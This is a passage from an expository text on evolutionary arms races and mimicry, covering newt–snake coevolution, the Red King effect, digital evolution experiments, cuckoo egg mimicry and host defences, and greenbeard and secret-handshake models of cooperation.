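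Hanifin, Brodie and Brodie (2008), in *Phenotypic Mismatches Reveal Escape from Arms-Race Coevolution*, compared newts and snakes at 28 sites between British Columbia and southern California. For each site they estimated the dose of toxin that would halve an average snake's speed and compared it with the amount in local newts. They counted a site as mismatched if the newts had too little toxin to affect the snakes or too much for any snake to eat them. Ten sites, or 36 percent, were mismatched, and the snakes were ahead at all ten.

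At six of these sites, the newts had little or no toxin, and the snakes had about as much resistance as related species that had mostly never evolved alongside toxic newts, so there may never have been much of a race there. At the other four, in the San Francisco Bay Area and the central Sierra Nevada, moderately to highly toxic newts live alongside the most resistant snakes known. Only these four, 14 percent of the total, look like places where the snakes escaped after both sides had escalated.

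The escape may last because it removes the pressure on newts to become more toxic. If the snakes can eat every newt they meet, a slightly more toxic newt survives no better than its neighbours. Hanifin and colleagues suggest that the snakes got ahead in big steps, through genes with large effects. They call the escape "at least temporary", since mutations or newts arriving from elsewhere could restart the race. Human defenders could restart an arms race more easily, because they can design a much stronger check without needing each small improvement to be useful on its own.

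The mismatches are compatible with a strong correlation between newt toxicity and snake resistance. Hanifin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 across their sites, and *The geographic mosaic of arms race coevolution*, a later study of the same animals, shows that toxicity closely tracks resistance along a north–south line. These results mean only that the more toxic newts live where the more resistant snakes live, and the snakes could still be ahead at every site.

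Victims can escape too. *Enemy escape*, which compares the ways this happens, classes escape through a new defence as anything from transient, when an arms race follows, to definitive. It classes escape by invading new territory as definitive. New defences bring large changes whether the escape is transient or definitive, so by this classification the size of the first gain wouldn't determine how long it lasts.

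Cycles can arise when no defence works against every attacker. Suppose hosts have one of two gene variants, and each of two types of parasite can infect only one kind of host. When one kind of host becomes common, the parasite that infects it spreads. Those hosts then decline, the rarer kind becomes common, and the other parasite spreads. Because each side responds with a delay, the frequencies can keep rising and falling.

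Queller and Strassmann report that biologists have recorded only a few such cycles in nature, including one among three types of male lizard with different mating strategies. The evidence for hosts and parasites is less direct, because researchers have inferred cycles from time-shift experiments, which test parasites from one date against hosts from earlier and later dates. One used water fleas and a bacterial parasite preserved in layers of sediment, and another used stored samples of Australian flax and a fungus that infects it.

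A time-shift experiment can distinguish a cycle from steady escalation. Under steady escalation, today's parasites should beat past hosts more easily than current ones. In a cycle, they may fail against hosts from a few years earlier because they have adapted to a different type. An old defence can therefore work again once attackers are no longer adapted to it, as also happens in some repeated games.

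### When the slower side gains more

Dawkins and Krebs's example of a mutual optimum is the coevolution of flowers and bees, in which both sides benefit. Partners in such a relationship, called a *mutualism*, can still have conflicting interests in how the gains are divided. Fig wasps, for example, pollinate figs but lay their eggs in ovules that could have become seeds, and figs have evolved to make the ovules harder to reach.

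In 2003 Carl Bergstrom and Michael Lachmann showed that the more slowly evolving partner in a mutualism can get the larger share. They called this the *Red King effect*. *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games* (Gokhale and Traulsen, 2013) restates the model and extends it to larger groups. In the original version, members of two species meet in pairs, and each is either generous or selfish. The table lists the payoff to species 1 first.

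| | Species 2 is generous | Species 2 is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Species 1 is generous | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 2 |
| Species 1 is selfish | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Generosity yields a higher payoff than selfishness only when less than two-thirds of the other species is generous. Under replicator dynamics, one species almost always ends up entirely generous and the other entirely selfish, with the selfish species receiving twice the payoff. The starting mix and how fast each species evolves determine which one becomes selfish.

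If both species start less than two-thirds generous, both become more generous. The faster one usually passes two-thirds first, and the slower one then does better by turning selfish. If both start above two-thirds, both become more selfish. The faster one usually drops below the threshold first, and the slower one then does better by being generous. Four times as many starting mixes have both species below the threshold as have both above it, so the slower species wins more often. When one species evolved at an eighth of the other's speed, most starting mixes led to the outcome that favoured the slower species.

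Gokhale and Traulsen found that this result can reverse in larger groups. If there are 20 players and one generous player is still enough to produce the benefit, the threshold falls from two-thirds to about 6 percent. In most starting mixes, both species are above this threshold, and the faster-evolving one usually ends up selfish.

The Red King effect also requires a shared gain to divide. McLean and colleagues cite earlier modelling in which faster evolution was always an advantage when one species lived at the other's expense. A trader that changes its terms slowly might therefore get a better deal from honest partners, but its slowness would not protect it from cheats.

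### Arms races between computer programs

Researchers can rarely watch animals through thousands of generations of an arms race, but they can watch programs. Wagner, Zaman and colleagues (2013), in *Behavioral Strategy Chases Promote the Evolution of Prey Intelligence*, used Avida, software in which small programs copy themselves with random mutations and compete for food on a grid. Each run began with nine identical prey that wandered about and tried to eat whatever was there. In 30 of the 60 main runs, a mutation could add an instruction to attack other organisms, so predators could evolve. Each run lasted about 19,500 prey generations.

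Some of what followed was ordinary escalation. By the end, prey that had evolved with predators based 9.4 percent of their actions on information from their surroundings, compared with 5 percent for prey that had evolved without predators.

But prey also became better at avoiding attack during long periods when this percentage hardly changed. They were switching between strategies of similar complexity, much as an animal might zigzag, hide or stop suddenly instead of running faster. Wagner and colleagues call this a *strategy chase*. In 27 of the 30 runs with predators, prey settled into patterns of movement clearly different from those of prey that had never faced predators. They moved a lot, but less than at their peak, so they were not simply evolving to move more.

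In time-shift tests, predators from the middle of a run attacked early prey most often and late prey least often. Later predators also attacked mid-run prey more often than earlier predators did. Both sides were therefore improving, which would not happen in a pure cycle.

Prey that had evolved with predators also had an advantage in new environments without any. Each population competed there against 30 that had evolved without predators, and typically won 23 or 24 of those contests. The ability to sense and avoid predators had apparently helped them evolve the ability to sense and find food. This was an absolute gain, so it wouldn't show up in a comparison of predators with prey.

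The experiment could not show whether predators would have driven the prey extinct, because the software blocked successful attacks whenever fewer than 700 prey remained. Wagner and colleagues also did not examine to what extent each side's changes were responses to the other's.

Newer work replaces random mutation with language models. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had models evolve programs for Core War, a game in which programs called warriors fight for control of a simulated computer. A warrior wins by crashing its opponents and being the last one running. Code and data share the same memory, so warriors can overwrite their opponents' instructions and their own.

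In each round, the system evolved a new warrior against all the earlier ones. Warriors from separate runs became generally robust and increasingly alike in behaviour. This race is symmetric, with no cooperators to protect, but the choice of opponents matters for defenders too. A warrior evolved only against the latest champion could lose the ability to beat older ones, and the race could cycle through the same strategies. Developers who test a check only against the newest disguise may leave it open to one that exploiters gave up years ago.

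## How long hosts' defences against brood parasites last

Parental care is a form of cooperation that outsiders can exploit. Parent birds spend weeks incubating eggs and feeding chicks, which normally benefits them because the chicks carry their genes. *Brood parasites*, such as cuckoos, lay their eggs in other birds' nests and leave the hosts to raise the chicks. A cuckoo chick usually throws out or outcompetes the hosts' own young, so the hosts typically raise none of their own. Biologists can measure the hosts' defences by putting a foreign egg in a nest and checking a few days later whether it is still there. At some sites they have repeated these tests over decades and seen the defences change.

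### From acceptance to egg signatures

Birds with no history of parasitism mostly accept foreign eggs. Once parasites arrive, hosts that throw out odd-looking eggs raise more young, and rejection spreads. Parasites whose eggs happen to resemble the hosts' eggs then do better, and the resemblance, called *egg mimicry*, improves over generations. The common cuckoo has split into several races, many of which lay eggs that match a particular host's. In *Host learning selects for the coevolution of greater egg mimicry*, Xu, Servedio and colleagues (2023) note that hosts of the cuckoo races with the most accurate mimicry reject 60 to 100 percent of foreign eggs, while hosts of races with poorer mimicry reject 0 to 40 percent.

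Mimicry can remove most of the benefit of rejection. *Reed Warbler Hosts Fine-Tune their Defenses* (Thorogood and Davies, 2013) reports that in 1985 and 1986, reed warblers at Wicken Fen in eastern England rejected 31 of 42 model eggs that looked unlike their own, but only 1 of 25 painted to resemble the eggs of cuckoos that specialise in reed warblers. These figures roughly indicate how well rejection worked before cuckoos adapted to these hosts and how well it works now. Rejection still had some value when the birds had another clue. The birds rejected 9 of 23 mimetic eggs after researchers showed them a model cuckoo at the nest.

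Hosts can respond to mimicry by learning or evolving to notice smaller differences between eggs. They can also evolve so that each female lays eggs with her own combination of colour and pattern, called an *egg signature*. A parasite's egg that matches one female's signature will then look different from the eggs in most other nests.

### Fine discrimination and varied eggs

In *How to evade a coevolving brood parasite*, Spottiswoode and Stevens (2011) compared these two defences in three species of African warbler that the cuckoo finch parasitises at a site in southern Zambia. In each of 221 nests, they replaced one egg with an egg from another nest of the same species and recorded whether the owners removed the new egg within three days. They also measured the eggs' colour, brightness and pattern, using what is known about birds' vision.

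| | Tawny-flanked prinia | Rattling cisticola | Red-faced cisticola |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nests where cuckoo finches laid | Over 19% | None recorded | Over 8% |
| Variability of eggs | 0.651 | 0.461 | 0.381 |
| Difference that triggers rejection | 0.467 | 0.374 | 0.283 |
| Estimated rejection of cuckoo finch eggs | 49% | Not applicable | 52% |

The variability score is the average difference between two eggs of the same species across ten measurements. A quarter of the eggs that hosts rejected differed from the hosts' own by less than the figure below the score. Prinias have the most varied eggs and discriminate least finely between eggs, while red-faced cisticolas have the least varied eggs and discriminate most finely.

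To see how well each defence works, Spottiswoode and Stevens paired host eggs at random with real cuckoo finch eggs and used the results of egg swaps to estimate the chance of rejection. The average chances were almost the same. Spottiswoode and Stevens suggest that success with one defence weakens selection for the other, since a host that already catches many parasites has less to gain from a second defence.

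The evidence that the defences are equally good is fairly thin. The researchers had only seven cuckoo finch eggs from red-faced cisticola nests, and in both species the traits they measured explained only about a quarter of the variation in hosts' decisions. But both defences evidently work against a parasite that has already evolved mimicry. The cuckoo finch split from its closest relatives about 20 million years ago, so it may have had a long time to overcome its hosts' defences, yet the hosts still seem to throw out about half of its eggs.

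### Fifty years of changing eggs

A rejection rate of about half could also be one stage in a contest that the parasites are slowly winning. In *Chase-away evolution maintains imperfect mimicry in a brood parasite–host system*, Dixit, Lund and colleagues (2023) looked for signs of this by scoring the complexity of the patterns on 414 prinia eggs and 162 cuckoo finch eggs from 1970 to 2020. Prinia eggs have more complex patterns than cuckoo finch eggs, and prinias tend to reject eggs that differ from their own in complexity. Cuckoo finches should therefore evolve more complex patterns, and prinias even more complex ones to stay ahead.

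Complexity was an estimated 16 percent higher in eggs from 2012–2020 than in eggs from 1970–2002, and the rate of increase didn't detectably differ between the species. Mimicry didn't detectably improve. A statistical classifier using only complexity assigned 72 percent of the older eggs and 70 percent of the newer ones to the right species. Earlier work by Spottiswoode and Stevens, which Thorogood and Davies summarise, had also shown that hosts' eggs can become more distinctive within a few decades if parasitism continues.

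The prinias' change was probably still worth a good deal, since the parasites' eggs would otherwise have become harder to tell apart from theirs.

The study is correlational, but the obvious alternative explanations seem unlikely. The main predators at the site are snakes, which rely mostly on smell and infrared, and a warmer climate should favour eggs with fewer markings. It is harder to rule out that the parasites are slowly gaining, because only 34 of their eggs came from the earlier period and the central estimate was that complexity rose more slowly in prinias. Parasites are also under stronger selection, because all their eggs face rejection while most prinia nests never contain a parasitic egg. This is the reverse of the life-dinner principle.

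### What variety is worth

A rare type of egg is safer only until it spreads and parasites evolve to match it, as in other cycles between hosts and parasites. *How can distinct egg polymorphism be maintained* (Liang, Yang and Takasu, 2017) models this process with four types of egg, white or blue and either spotted or plain. In its example, hosts accept 80 percent of parasite eggs of their own type, 10 percent of those that differ only in colour or only in spots, and 1 percent of those that differ in both.

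Hosts accept about 25 percent of parasite eggs if all four egg types are equally common in both species, but would accept 80 percent if every bird laid the same type. Variety can therefore protect the host population for a long time, even though no single type keeps its advantage.

The four types settle at equal frequencies if mutations change an egg's colour or spots often enough, and otherwise their frequencies keep cycling. In the example, they settle if each trait mutates in more than about 2 in 1,000 birds per generation. Liang and colleagues think the real rate is nearer 1 in 10,000, which would mean cycles. The length of a cycle is proportional to 1/√*P*, where *P* is the share of nests that parasites use, so cycles last twice as long when parasitism is a quarter as common.

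In southern China, the rufescent prinia lays all four egg types, but researchers have found only the two spotted types in its parasite, the plaintive cuckoo. Prinias that lay plain eggs should have an advantage for now. The model predicts that if a mutation produced cuckoos that lay plain eggs, they would spread and the prinias' advantage would disappear. Such cuckoos may already exist but be too rare to appear in a small sample.

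### Mistakes with their own eggs

A strict host rejects more parasite eggs but is also more likely to throw out an odd-looking egg of its own. Suppose a host lays four eggs, a cuckoo removes one when it lays, and the cuckoo chick would kill the other three. A strict host rejects half of cuckoo eggs, but it also throws out one of its own in 5 percent of nests that have no cuckoo egg. If cuckoos use 24 percent of nests, strictness saves an average of 0.36 eggs per nest and loses 0.04. If they use 1 percent, it saves 0.015 and loses 0.05. Strictness benefits the host only if cuckoos use more than about 3 percent of nests.

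Hosts can also damage their own eggs while removing the parasite's egg. When reed warblers at Wicken Fen ejected a model egg in 1985 and 1986, they lost at least one of their own in 8 of 17 cases. The loss may be smaller with real cuckoo eggs, which birds can puncture.

The zitting cisticola, a host of the cuckoo finch, largely avoids the trade-off between rejecting parasitic eggs and mistakenly rejecting its own. Dixit, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical identity signatures can reduce host error rates during brood parasitism*, found that its eggs fall into six distinct types, with a white or blue background and dark speckles, pale speckles or pale blotches. In 90 trials with eggs from other nests, the birds rejected 51 of 52 eggs of a different type from their own and accepted 35 of 38 of the same type. They threw out an egg of their own only once. A female's eggs are nearly always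 of one type, so she can ignore small differences and still reject most parasitic eggs.

Dixit and colleagues paired host eggs at random with real cuckoo finch eggs and estimated that zitting cisticolas would accept 15 percent of the cuckoo finch eggs and prinias 35 percent. The cisticola rate is close to the one in six that would match by chance if all six egg types were equally common. Copying one type more accurately wouldn't help a parasite in nests with the other five. It would have to choose nests where the eggs match its own, which cuckoo finches don't appear to do. The prinia rate implies that prinias reject 65 percent of cuckoo finch eggs, well above the 49 percent that Spottiswoode and Stevens estimated, so these simulated rates are only approximate.

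### How defences fade when cuckoos decline

Cuckoos laid eggs in 24 percent of reed warbler nests at Wicken Fen in 1985 and only 1 percent in 2012. The number of reed warblers hardly changed, but Thorogood and Davies found that the warblers' defences weakened. The table shows how many model eggs the warblers rejected.

| Model egg | 1985–1986 | 1997 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlike the hosts' eggs | 31 of 42 (74%) | 32 of 126 (25%) | 11 of 59 (19%) |
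| Mimetic | 1 of 25 (4%) | 6 of 39 (15%) | 3 of 26 (12%) |
| Mimetic, after seeing a model cuckoo | 9 of 23 (39%) | 5 of 30 (17%) | 1 of 14 (7%) |

According to the paper's abstract, rejection of eggs unlike the hosts' own fell from 61 to 11 percent (figures presumably taken from a fitted trend), and the share of pairs that mobbed a model cuckoo at the nest fell from 90 to 38 percent. The birds mobbed jays and sparrowhawks about as often as before, so they had not become less aggressive in general.

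The inspection game predicts that burdensome vigilance will decline like this when exploiters are rare. But the hosts' defences probably didn't cause the cuckoos' decline. Thorogood and Davies think the more likely cause was less food in the breeding season or worse conditions on migration or in Africa.

The hosts' weaker defences have been attributed to flexible behaviour, because the change was too fast for genetic evolution alone and no larger than the differences among birds facing different risks within a single year. *Phenotypic plasticity in Reed Warbler defence against brood parasitism* similarly describes reed warblers that were about equally able to recognise foreign eggs but rejected them more often when the risk of parasitism was higher.

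A flexible defence can return quickly. Davies and Welbergen found in *Social transmission of a host defense against cuckoo parasitism* that reed warblers mobbed cuckoos more after watching their neighbours do so. Watching neighbours mob a harmless parrot had no such effect. But if cuckoos came back to Wicken Fen, few birds there would have any experience of them to pass on. In 1997 and 2012, even seeing a model cuckoo at the nest no longer made the birds more likely to reject eggs.

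Other defences can last long after the threat has gone. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Brood parasitism and egg recognition in three bunting hosts of the cuckoos*, cite the red-billed leiothrix, a cuckoo host introduced to Hawaii 150 years ago that still readily rejects foreign eggs. By contrast, village weavers introduced to places without their usual cuckoo have evolved less varied eggs. Varied eggs may be a disadvantage when there are no parasites, because some colours give less protection from the sun. But less variety also makes foreign eggs harder to detect, and the weavers can't restore it through behaviour alone.

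### Learning can improve the forgeries

Xu and colleagues tested whether encountering one foreign egg makes a host more likely to reject the next. They put a model cowbird egg in some American robins' nests and a robin-like model egg in others. The robins rejected 21 of 24 cowbird-like eggs and 2 of 21 robin-like ones. A day later, they added a deep blue egg to each nest, a type that robins reject about half the time. Robins that had received the cowbird-like egg rejected the blue egg in 18 of 23 nests, compared with 9 of 20 nests for robins that had received the robin-like egg.

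The researchers then modelled what such learning does to both species over many generations. Each host lays two clutches, and egg size stands in for any visible trait:

- A host compares the two largest eggs in her nest. The larger the gap between them, the more likely she is to throw out the largest, and the chance is one half when the gap equals her inherited threshold.
- If she throws out an egg from her first clutch, her threshold for the second falls by *ε* times the gap, where *ε* is the strength of learning. It falls even if the egg was her own.
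- The threshold and the size of both species' eggs evolve until they settle.

In the model, stronger learning led hosts to evolve lower thresholds, so they were stricter even before they had learned anything, although learning might be expected to reduce the need for inherited strictness. Stronger learning also led parasites to evolve closer mimicry when there were two cowbird females for every hundred host females, which is enough to parasitise a fifth of nests if each cowbird lays ten eggs.

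With more parasites or very strong learning, the parasites' eggs became smaller than the hosts' own. Hosts then threw out their own eggs by mistake more often, and with very strong learning they evolved to be less strict again. This result depends on the assumption that hosts only ever throw out the largest egg. Xu and colleagues expect that real hosts would start rejecting unusually small eggs too.

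The model gives a reason to doubt that better learning gives hosts a growing advantage, since better learning also selects for better forgeries by the parasites. It doesn't settle whether hosts end up better off, because its main results are about thresholds and mimicry rather than how many young the hosts raise.

### Victory, coexistence, acceptance and new hosts

*Outcomes of Brood Parasite–Host Interactions Mediated by Egg Matching* lists models of the contest between hosts and brood parasites that predict lasting mimicry, lasting mismatch, cycles or stable mixtures of egg types, depending on their assumptions about inheritance and selection.

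Some hosts may have defeated their parasites. The rattling cisticola lays moderately varied eggs and is moderately good at telling foreign eggs from its own. Spottiswoode and Stevens found no parasitism in 211 breeding records from their site, but they think the bird is probably a former host because the cuckoo finch parasitises it elsewhere in Africa. In southwestern China, Zhang and colleagues found cuckoo eggs in only 2 of 337 nests of two bunting species, yet both species rejected about 89 percent of blue model eggs. They too may have defeated a parasite in the past. But the evidence for past parasitism is mostly the defence itself, and ground-nesting birds might remove strange objects for other reasons, such as to avoid attracting predators.

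Other contests between hosts and parasites continue without either side winning. Zhang and colleagues cite studies of great reed warblers in which the rates of parasitism and egg rejection both stayed essentially the same for 70 years.

Many hosts accept parasites' eggs. Their defences may not have had time to evolve, which biologists call *evolutionary lag*. Magpies in Spain fit this explanation, since their rejection of great spotted cuckoo eggs rose from 0 to 10 percent in ten years. Acceptance can also be an equilibrium. *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* suggests that rejecting eggs does some hosts more harm than accepting them, and that a long breeding season makes parasitism less harmful to hosts in Australia. "Mafia" cuckoos may also enforce acceptance by punishing hosts that reject their eggs.

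Hosts that accept a parasite's eggs may still defend themselves in other ways. *Thicker eggshells are not predicted by host egg ejection behaviour* (Holleley, Grieve and colleagues, 2022) reports that Australian hosts with dome-shaped nests rarely eject cuckoo eggs, which are hard to see in the dark interior. Some of these hosts reject cuckoo chicks instead, and the cuckoos have evolved chicks that look and sound like the hosts' own. A test that counted only rejected eggs would miss chick rejection.

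Parasites can also move to new hosts. Caves, Stevens and Spottiswoode (2017), in *Does coevolution with a shared parasite drive hosts to partition their defences*, cite a sample of 1,397 common cuckoo eggs, 12 percent of which were in nests of species whose eggs they didn't match. Most such eggs probably fail, but a few successes can found a new race of parasites. One host's successful defence may therefore shift the harm to another.

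Parasites' potential to switch hosts also limits how hosts can escape, because a host whose eggs come to resemble another host's may be exposed to parasites that already mimic that other host. Caves and colleagues found that a classifier could assign 82 percent of eggs from five parasitised warbler species to the right species, compared with 55 percent for six unparasitised ones. This suggests that hosts' eggs have evolved to differ from those of other hosts as well as from those of their parasites. In weaverbirds, however, the parasitised species' eggs overlapped extensively in appearance.

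### Parasites that cannot become cooperators

Hosts' defences can make brood parasites rarer or drive them to other species, but a cuckoo can't respond to stricter hosts by raising its own young. In the trading example, by contrast, many exploiters became honest when they couldn't disguise themselves. Brood parasitism is good evidence of how well detection keeps working against mimicry, but it may therefore understate the value of a check that deters people from cheating.

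Hosts and parasites are also separate species, so their numbers can change for unrelated reasons, as seems to have happened when cuckoos declined at Wicken Fen. In a market, by contrast, a rise in cheating means a fall in honesty. The timescales for cuckoos don't apply to markets either, because a cuckoo with a better-matched egg passes it on only to its descendants, whereas a cheat who finds a way past a check can share it with other cheats within days.

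## Exploiters that copy the marks of cooperators

Cooperators can avoid exploiters if they can recognise one another. A mark such as a badge, an accent or a password lets them cooperate with anyone who has it and refuse everyone else. Exploiters then gain by copying the mark, much as cuckoos do by laying eggs that resemble their hosts'. A copied mark can do more damage than a copied egg, because exploiters in the same population as cooperators can replace them entirely.

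### The secret handshake

In *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990), the economist Arthur Robson described how a mark can move a population from a worse equilibrium to a better one. A mutant sends a signal that doesn't lower its payoff, the "secret handshake", and notices whether its partner sends it too. Two mutants play the better equilibrium with each other, but a mutant behaves like everybody else when its partner doesn't send the signal. Mutants therefore earn as much as the rest of the population when they meet non-mutants, and more when they meet each other.

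Robson's argument covers games with several evolutionarily stable strategies. The Prisoner's Dilemma has only one, exploitation, so a handshake can't bring lasting cooperation there. Wiseman and Yilankaya (2001), in *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, studied what happens instead. With the payoffs in the earlier table (3 each for two cooperators, 1 each for two exploiters, and 5 and 0 when an exploiter meets a cooperator), the sequence is:

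1. Everyone exploits and earns 1.
2. Handshakers appear, who cooperate with each other and exploit everyone else. If they make up a share *h* of the population, they earn 1 + 2*h* while the others still earn 1. They spread until everyone signals, cooperates and earns 3.
3. An imitator appears, who sends the signal and then exploits. Among handshakers it earns 5 to their 3. Imitators spread until everyone signals and exploits, and all earn 1 again.
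4. The signal no longer distinguishes anyone. If it costs anything to send, exploiters who don't bother with it earn more, and it disappears. New handshakers can then invade.

Wiseman and Yilankaya allow the signal to have a cost, which makes the second step harder. If it cost 0.1, handshakers would earn more than exploiters only once they exceeded 5 percent of the population. In a small population, chance can take them past that point. Free signals create a different difficulty, because exploiters may already be using all of them, leaving none by which newcomers could recognise each other. Heller and Mohlin (2019) mention this problem when reviewing earlier work in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*.

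Cooperation keeps returning, and Wiseman and Yilankaya prove that it occurs a positive fraction of the time even as the probability of mutation approaches zero. A simple calculation suggests why. If handshakers take over after an average of 200 generations of exploitation, and a successful imitator appears 100 generations later, the population cooperates a third of the time. Making every mutation ten times rarer would lengthen both periods tenfold and leave the share at a third. The average payoff would be about 1.67, compared with 1 in a population that could not signal, so signalling would have a long-run advantage even though exploiters eventually copy every handshake.

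Copying is harmless where exploiting a cooperator earns less than cooperating with one. If an exploiter earned only 2 from a cooperator, an imitator among handshakers would earn less than the handshakers, and cooperation would last. *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2026) reports this contrast in a model where signals and responses to them evolve together. Cooperation survived in the Prisoner's Dilemma but remained exposed to exploitation, while it became almost universal in the stag hunt, where cooperating is best if the partner cooperates too.

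### Greenbeards and falsebeards

Biologists discuss the same problem through a thought experiment called the green beard. *Selfish genetic elements* credits Bill Hamilton with devising it and Richard Dawkins with naming it. A *greenbeard gene*, or set of closely linked genes, gives its carriers a visible label such as a green beard, the ability to recognise that label in others, and a tendency to help whoever has it.

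A *falsebeard* gene produces the label without the help. It can arise by mutation or when sexual reproduction reshuffles genes, according to *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality*, which concludes that altruism based on a green beard should be short-lived. The usual reply is that a single gene, or genes too close together to separate easily, may produce both the label and the help, so exploiters can't inherit one without the other. *Green beards in the light of indirect genetic effects* notes that this requirement led biologists to expect greenbeards to be rare.

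Researchers have nevertheless found several greenbeard genes, and a mutant of one is close to a falsebeard, a cheat that displays the cooperators' signal without cooperating. Cells of the social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* gather when food runs out. Some become spores, and others die forming the stalk that holds the spores up. The cells recognise each other through a signal protein and a matching receptor. Katoh-Kurasawa, Lehmann and Shaulsky (2024), in *The greenbeard gene tgrB1 regulates altruism and cheating in Dictyostelium discoideum*, mixed normal cells with two kinds of mutant. Mutants with an activated receptor ended up in the stalk, while the normal cells produced more spores. Mutants with no receptor produced more spores, while the normal cells formed more of the stalk. Losing one gene was enough to create these cheats, which presumably still displayed the signal.

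Some cheats in greenbeard systems harm cooperators without copying their label, so they are not falsebeards. In fission yeast, a gene called *gsf2* makes cells stick together in clumps that protect them from stress. *A gradient green-beard gene in fission yeast* reports that cells without the gene harm those that have it when the two grow together. The cells without the gene lack both the label and the helpful behaviour, and they probably harm the others by competing for resources.

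### Changing the mark

Cooperators may stay ahead by adopting new marks. *Chromodynamics of Cooperation in Finite Populations* compares this to fashion. When few people know about a trend, they can recognise each other by their clothes. Once many others have picked up the trend, the early adopters switch to something new. Vincent Jansen and Minus van Baalen modelled this turnover in 2006, using many coexisting beard colours as the marks.

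In the handshake example, a new tag helps cooperators as the first one did. Cooperators who carry it earn 1, like everyone else, against exploiters with the old tag, but they earn 3 with each other. They prosper until exploiters copy the new tag, and by then another may have appeared. Varied tags can therefore protect cooperators, as varied eggs protect some hosts.

New tags must appear often enough to replace copied ones, but cooperators whose tags changed constantly would fail to recognise each other. The simulations in *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* fit this expectation. Cooperation did especially well when signals mutated at a moderate rate and strategies mutated rarely, which let the population discover new signals without losing useful rules for responding to them. Very strong selection reduced cooperation by making exploitative responses more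 effective.

### Crozier's paradox

A recognition system can also lose its value before any exploiter copies a mark. Many animals help relatives, and some may identify them by inherited tags. Suppose 70 percent of a population carries one tag, 30 percent carries another, and each animal helps anyone whose tag matches its own. An animal with the common tag finds a match in 70 percent of its meetings, and one with the rare tag in only 30 percent. Animals with the common tag therefore get more help, so the tag spreads until every animal has it and it no longer distinguishes relatives from others. Recognition depends on a variety of tags, but helping animals with matching tags removes that variety, a problem known as *Crozier's paradox*.

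Scott, Grafen and West (2022), in *Multiple social encounters can eliminate Crozier's paradox and stabilise genetic kin recognition*, propose a solution in which animals meet several others before each social interaction. If the animals in the example could meet ten others before choosing a partner, those with the rare tag would find a match about 97 percent of the time and those with the common tag almost always, so the common tag would lose nearly all of its advantage.

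Two unrelated animals are unlikely to share a rare tag by coincidence, so animals with rare tags are better at finding relatives and avoiding uncooperative cheats. In the model of Scott and colleagues, this advantage maintains the tag diversity that recognition depends on. The solution requires that animals can spend time searching for partners, and a species whose members must interact with whoever is nearest would still face the paradox.

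An older proposal was that parasites maintain the variety in tags, because parasites adapted to common tags would give rare ones an advantage. Scott, Grafen and West (2023), in *Host–parasite coevolution and the stability of genetic kin recognition*, found that this often fails, because coevolution with parasites causes swings in which some tags become common. Parasites can still maintain variety indirectly if animals use a neutral stretch of DNA as the tag and inherit it along with the genes that parasites act on.

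Conflict among cooperators may also help. Some soil bacteria exchange membrane material with cells that have a matching surface protein, and this exchange can also deliver lethal toxins. *Infectious polymorphic toxins delivered by outer membrane exchange discriminate kin in myxobacteria* suggests that a strain under attack benefits from altering its surface protein, because it escapes the toxins and can still exchange material with its own kind. Changing a single amino acid in the protein can be enough.

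### Fangblennies and the value of being rare

On coral reefs, cleaner wrasses eat parasites off larger fish, which hold still to be cleaned. The bluestriped fangblenny is coloured much like a young cleaner wrasse, but it tears off their scales and flesh. In *Frequency-dependent success of aggressive mimics in a cleaning symbiosis*, Cheney and Côté (2005) found that its attacks on four reefs near Hoga, Indonesia, succeeded more often where fangblennies were rarer relative to cleaners.

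Biologists expect mimicry to work less well as mimics become more common, an example of *negative frequency dependence*. In *Batesian mimicry*, a harmless animal resembles a harmful one. A bird that tries to eat a wasp learns to avoid striped insects, which also protects harmless striped flies. As flies become more common relative to wasps, birds more often find that striped insects are edible, so stripes protect both flies and wasps less. *Hypotheses for the Adaptive Maintenance of Phenotypic Polymorphisms* explains that mimics and non-mimics of one species can then coexist, if mimicry loses its advantage before every member becomes a mimic. The fangblenny is an *aggressive mimic*, which resembles something useful to its victims, but as its numbers rise, its success can fall for the same reason.

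Frequency dependence stops a copied mark from becoming worthless, but it may leave cooperators with very little benefit. If a client gains 1 from a real cleaner and loses 4 to a mimic, it should approach a fish with cleaner colours as long as fewer than one in five are mimics. Mimics do well below that level and badly above it, so their share would tend to settle there, where the client's expected gain is zero. The mark keeps its value in the long run only if something else holds mimics below that level, such as a shortage of food or clients that learn to recognise mimics.

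Some clients seem to learn. *Who Resembles Whom* describes another fish, the false-cleanerfish blenny, which resembles the cleaner wrasse very precisely, but experienced fish still learn to avoid or attack it. However, Cheney and Côté found that fangblennies also did better on reefs with more potential victims, perhaps because each victim met too few mimics to learn from them. A cheat in a large market with many newcomers would have the same advantage.

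The ratio of mimics to models may matter less than biologists usually assume. In the simulation in *Optimal-Foraging Predator Favors Commensalistic Batesian Mimicry*, protection depended on the total number of harmful models, and adding mimics often did the models no harm. Many experiments had held the total number of prey constant, so more mimics always meant fewer models.

Fangblennies may not fool their victims. Johnson and Hull (2006), in *Interactions between fangblennies (Plagiotremus rhinorhynchus) and their potential victims*, watched 14 fangblennies on a reef near the same island. If the disguise worked as a lure, fish that posed for cleaning should have been easy targets. But fangblennies ignored 63.6 percent of these fish, and only 7.4 percent of attacks on them succeeded, compared with 71.6 percent of surprise attacks. Johnson and Hull think the resemblance mainly lets fangblennies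 hunt where adult cleaners are common, perhaps by fooling the cleaners. The results are hard to reconcile with a simple lure, though cleaner colours may still make passing fish less wary. Cheney and Côté's finding is therefore better evidence that rarity helps fangblennies than it is of how the disguise works.

### Emotions as a mark of honesty

People may also recognise cooperators by signs of emotion. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function, Would He Want One with a Conscience?* (1987), the economist Robert Frank asked how honest people could survive among opportunists. He argued that a conscience shows in signs that are hard to fake, such as a blush. Honest people can therefore find each other, but studying a partner closely takes effort.

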